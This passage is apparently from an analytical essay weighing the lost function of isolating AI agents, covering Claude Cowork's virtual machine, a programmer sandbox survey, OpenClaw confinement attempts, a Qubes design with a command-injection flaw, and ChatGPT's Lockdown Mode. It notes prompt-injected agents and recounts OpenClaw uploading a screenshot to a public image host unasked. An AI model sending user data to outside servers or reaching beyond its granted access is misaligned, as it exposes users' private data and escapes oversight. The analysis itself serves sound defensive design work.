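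A benchmark can show that isolation blocks a task only if the task needs something that isolation withholds. Researchers usually leave out such tasks because, to get comparable results each time, they put all the necessary files and services inside the test environment. That environment seldom includes anyone's real bank account, a database on their laptop or a shop the researchers didn't anticipate. Suppose 12 of a person's 100 monthly requests need something of this kind. A benchmark built from the other 88 would show no lost tasks, even with thousands more like them.

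Real requests are a better source. The developer can collect them before turning isolation on, because people soon stop asking for things that an agent can't do. The boundary can also run for a while in a mode that records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Chromium's code has a setting like this for an agent's moves to new websites. The record should include tasks that people gave up on, and someone has to check whether each blocked action was needed, since agents often try things they don't need to do.

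Published figures are also hard to compare. Sandlock's 5 milliseconds is the time to start a command, DeltaBox's 10.83 milliseconds is the time to save a state, and IsolateGPT's 30% is the extra time to answer a question, so they can't be ranked. Rashidi's review of work on coding agents found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark.

### What Anthropic moved out of the virtual machine

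Users find problems that benchmarks miss. Anthropic originally ran all of Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, including the agent loop, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all. Anthropic then moved the loop onto the user's computer, so Claude can still respond and help find the fault. The code that Claude runs stays in the virtual machine, under the same limits on files and network connections, and Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal.

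Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. These are programs on the user's computer that give an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Inside the virtual machine they were harder to audit, and updates to the machine could break them. Some didn't work there at all because they had to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as a database. Moving them out restored those lost functions, but a misled agent may now be able to use whatever access the tools have. Anthropic treats them like any other software a user might install and lets a company's administrators decide which ones to allow.

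A graph of memory use wouldn't reveal that a sandbox failed to start or a tool couldn't connect, so a developer should count each of these failures as a lost task.

The virtual machine also affected people who weren't using the agent, because companies' security software couldn't monitor activity inside it. An employee could finish every task without noticing this, but some security teams must be able to monitor every computer to meet compliance requirements. Anthropic advises other developers to expect to discuss this early. A trial with a company should therefore include its security staff as well as the people who give the agent work.

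### How many programmers use a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, a sandbox that runs coding agents in a small virtual machine on a Mac. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38%) were running them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 never had.

The 33 people with experience of sandboxes complained more about inconvenience than about speed. Eight said they had to set everything up from scratch, eight had trouble with network connections, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed their machine. Six of the seven who had stopped using sandboxes said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. The numbers are small, but faster sandboxes probably would not have kept many of these users.

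Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of any good options, and 9 said the benefit didn't seem worth the effort. People could choose more than one answer, but a lack of awareness or interest seems to have kept more of them from using a sandbox than any experience of lost function.

The survey can't show how common sandboxes are. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and courses at Georgia Tech. A third of the respondents worked in security, so Prasakis thinks adoption among programmers in general is probably much lower than the survey's 38%. But seven of the 35 who had never used a sandbox said the one built into their coding agent was enough. If they were running it, 33 of the 68 respondents, or nearly half, had some isolation. The question seems to have measured whether people had chosen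 a sandbox rather than whether they had one.

SideKernel is designed to address the complaints. It automatically gives the agent the folder the user is working in, makes programs running in the sandbox available to the rest of the computer, and keeps installed software from one session to the next. The agent can ask for a file from elsewhere, and the user approves the request in a window outside the sandbox. Some of these conveniences weaken the protection. For example, a misled agent could delete everything in the shared folder.

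Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other sandboxes on 23 features drawn from the complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12 each. Prasakis built SideKernel and chose the tests, which probably favored it. All five still lacked some function. If a programmer edited a file on the Mac, a program watching that file inside the sandbox received no notification. SideKernel also runs Linux, so an agent inside it can't test an ordinary Mac application.

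### Running OpenClaw in a sandbox

OpenClaw, the popular agent that runs on the user's own computer, has an optional sandbox, which its documentation lists as off by default. When the sandbox is on, the agent's file and shell tools run inside it, but OpenClaw's central process and any tools the user has exempted run outside.

One developer tried a stricter approach while packaging OpenClaw as a snap, a Linux software format that can limit a program to declared permissions. In the snap forum thread *Classic confinement request for openclaw*, the developer describes running the agent under the strict setting and recording each blocked action. The list of blocked actions never became final, because the agent kept trying to open new files and run new programs. The developer therefore asked for the "classic" setting, which lets the agent do anything its user can, and recommended running it in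 a separate container.

This is stronger evidence of lost function than most benchmarks provide, because the list came from what the agent tried to do. It fits the earlier contrast with browser extensions, whose developers could list in advance what they needed. But it is one developer's experience, and the thread doesn't show how many refusals stopped a task. A list of individual files may never stop changing, even when a list of three or four folders would be enough.

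Putting the whole agent in a container avoids the list. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran OpenClaw and two other agents under gVisor, the protective layer Anthropic uses for its chat service. The agents could browse the web and run code, but the setup needed workarounds, such as fixed network addresses for some containers. Perot and Chen admit that this arrangement makes little practical sense, as they built it to show that the software works.

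In their demonstration, they asked OpenClaw for a screenshot of a web page. Its chat window couldn't display the picture, so OpenClaw uploaded it to a temporary image-hosting service and replied with the link. The page was public, so the upload did no harm. If the page had been a bank statement, the agent would have sent private data to a stranger's server, even with no attacker involved and gVisor working as intended. The container protected the computer but left the network open, which also let the agent finish the task.

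The demonstration gave the agents new accounts on a private chat server. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* similarly recommends running OpenClaw on a separate system and using dedicated accounts instead of the user's main ones. The Friday assistant would need a new mailbox, and its owner would have to forward each bill to it. This would keep private letters away from the assistant but bring back some of the chore.

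In *A Reasonably Secure Agentic System*, a Qubes user proposes a similar separation. OpenClaw runs in its own qube with network access and no private data. A script in dom0 accepts its requests, and the work happens in the user's existing qubes. The user has to confirm any request that changes something.

The script accepts three requests: open a web address, run a search and install a program. None returns anything to the agent, so it could open the owner's webmail but not read the bills there. The post describes a single prompt that opens YouTube in one qube, drafts an email in another and researches pelicans in a third, but the published script has no request for drafting an email, so the user would have to add it. Each added request would restore some function but also give an attacker another one to try to exploit.

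The script is also less safe than the post suggests. It checks the name of the destination qube but not the web address, so an address containing a quotation mark followed by a command could run that command in the destination qube. A participant in the discussion pointed out that the design treats reading as generally safe, although reading a password file isn't. The post describes how OpenClaw could fit into Qubes but includes no test results, so it gives no evidence that people could work that way.

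### What restricted modes give up

A vendor can also offer a restricted mode and tell users exactly what they will lose. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is the most explicit example. Users lose Agent Mode and Deep Research, and OpenAI also lists smaller losses. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web. It can't download files to analyze, and code it writes in Canvas, its editing window, can't use the network. Search results may be missing or out of date.

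| Restriction | What the user gives up | What stays outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode, on personal accounts | Live web pages, Agent Mode, Deep Research, web images, file downloads, finance and shopping features | Chats where the user turns it off, and network access in the coding agent Codex |
| Claude Code's sandbox | Changing files outside the project, and network access without permission | Commands that can't run inside it, if the user permits them |
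| Claude Cowork's virtual machine | Access to files outside the chosen folder | The agent loop and local tools |
| SideKernel's network switch | All internet access except to Claude's own service | Nothing, until the user approves turning the network back on |

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. That is fair for people who use those features, but someone who mostly asks questions about uploaded documents loses very little. The mode mainly restricts ways for data to get out, so a malicious instruction in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

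Companies can keep more functionality, because their administrators choose which connected apps remain available. OpenAI advises them to judge each action by who could see its effects. It recommends against letting an app write anything that an attacker might see, and suggests caution even when only trusted people can see the result. An assistant could then perhaps add a note to a private team calendar but not reply to a customer. This is more precise than turning off all write actions, but someone has to know who can see each calendar, folder and channel.

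### Isolation by default and by choice

Google could turn on Site Isolation for nearly all desktop Chrome users without them needing to know it existed. Coding agents come from many companies, and a programmer who wants a separate sandbox has to choose one. Prasakis lists 21 sandboxes besides SideKernel, and couldn't get one of them to run on either of two Macs.

The company that makes an agent can still set the default for its own product, as Anthropic did with Cowork's virtual machine. Such a default would reach the 21 people in Prasakis's survey who had never considered a sandbox. It would not persuade the nine who thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort, and they could move to a less restricted agent. Few people had a similar reason to leave Chrome, because their websites still worked.

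Defaults also determine what happens when isolation fails. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for instance because a component is missing, the program shows a warning and runs commands without it. A company can change a setting so that Claude Code stops instead. The default keeps the programmer working but leaves some people who have turned the sandbox on without its protection. Anthropic also tells users to run Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary if they switch off its permission requests. For those users, isolation makes uninterrupted work reasonable, so it can add function as well as remove it.

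To find out whether people keep isolation on, a developer therefore needs more than the number who enabled it. It is more useful to know:

- what share of sessions actually ran inside the boundary;
- how many users still had it on after a month, and why the others turned it off;
- how often users made exceptions;
- which tasks they moved to another agent or did by hand.

Without the last figure, the results can look much too good. For example, an owner might keep the Friday assistant in its sandbox for years but pay every bill through a different app.

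Opt-in figures are also biased because the people who choose isolation and keep it are likely to be those who lose least from it. Nine of the 26 current sandbox users in Prasakis's survey reported no significant difficulties, but this is weak evidence of how the other programmers would fare. Google avoided this bias by measuring overhead in equal-sized groups with and without Site Isolation. An agent's developer could do the same by turning isolation on for a random group of users who have agreed to take part and comparing the tasks finished by participants with and without it.

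### How the two prices change

The amount of money that isolation adds to compute costs usually falls over time, even when the percentage stays the same. *IsolateGPT* notes that a newer version of GPT-4o cost about a twelfth as much as the model it had tested. Suppose a query cost 10 cents without isolation and 18.5 cents with it. At a twelfth of the price, those figures would be about 0.8 and 1.5 cents. Isolation would still add 85%, but the extra cost would fall from 8.5 cents to less than one.

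Faster models could make some delays more noticeable. If a model takes two seconds to choose each step and the sandbox takes one second to save its state, saving takes a third of the time. If the model later needs only half a second, saving takes two-thirds. DeltaBox's 11 milliseconds would hardly matter in either case, so engineers have ways to avoid this delay. But progress is uneven, and some phones still can't isolate every website by default.

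Lost function is harder to predict. Better models can do more within the same boundary, as they did with CaMeL's fixed plans. If models also become reliably resistant to prompt injection, developers may be able to relax some boundaries. But more capable agents can also make better use of the access that a boundary denies them. Anthropic argues that as agents take on work that used to need a person or a whole team, more is lost by not deploying them. The damage a misled agent could do also grows, so the reasons to isolate agents and the reasons to give them more access both become stronger.

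Suppose an assistant saves its owner four minutes on each of ten weekly tasks, and isolation blocks two of them. The owner loses eight minutes a week. A few years later, a better model needs less access and isolation blocks only one of the ten tasks, but each task now saves an hour. The share of blocked tasks has halved, while the time lost has risen from eight minutes to sixty. An owner who put up with the sandbox before might now turn it off, even though it blocks fewer tasks.
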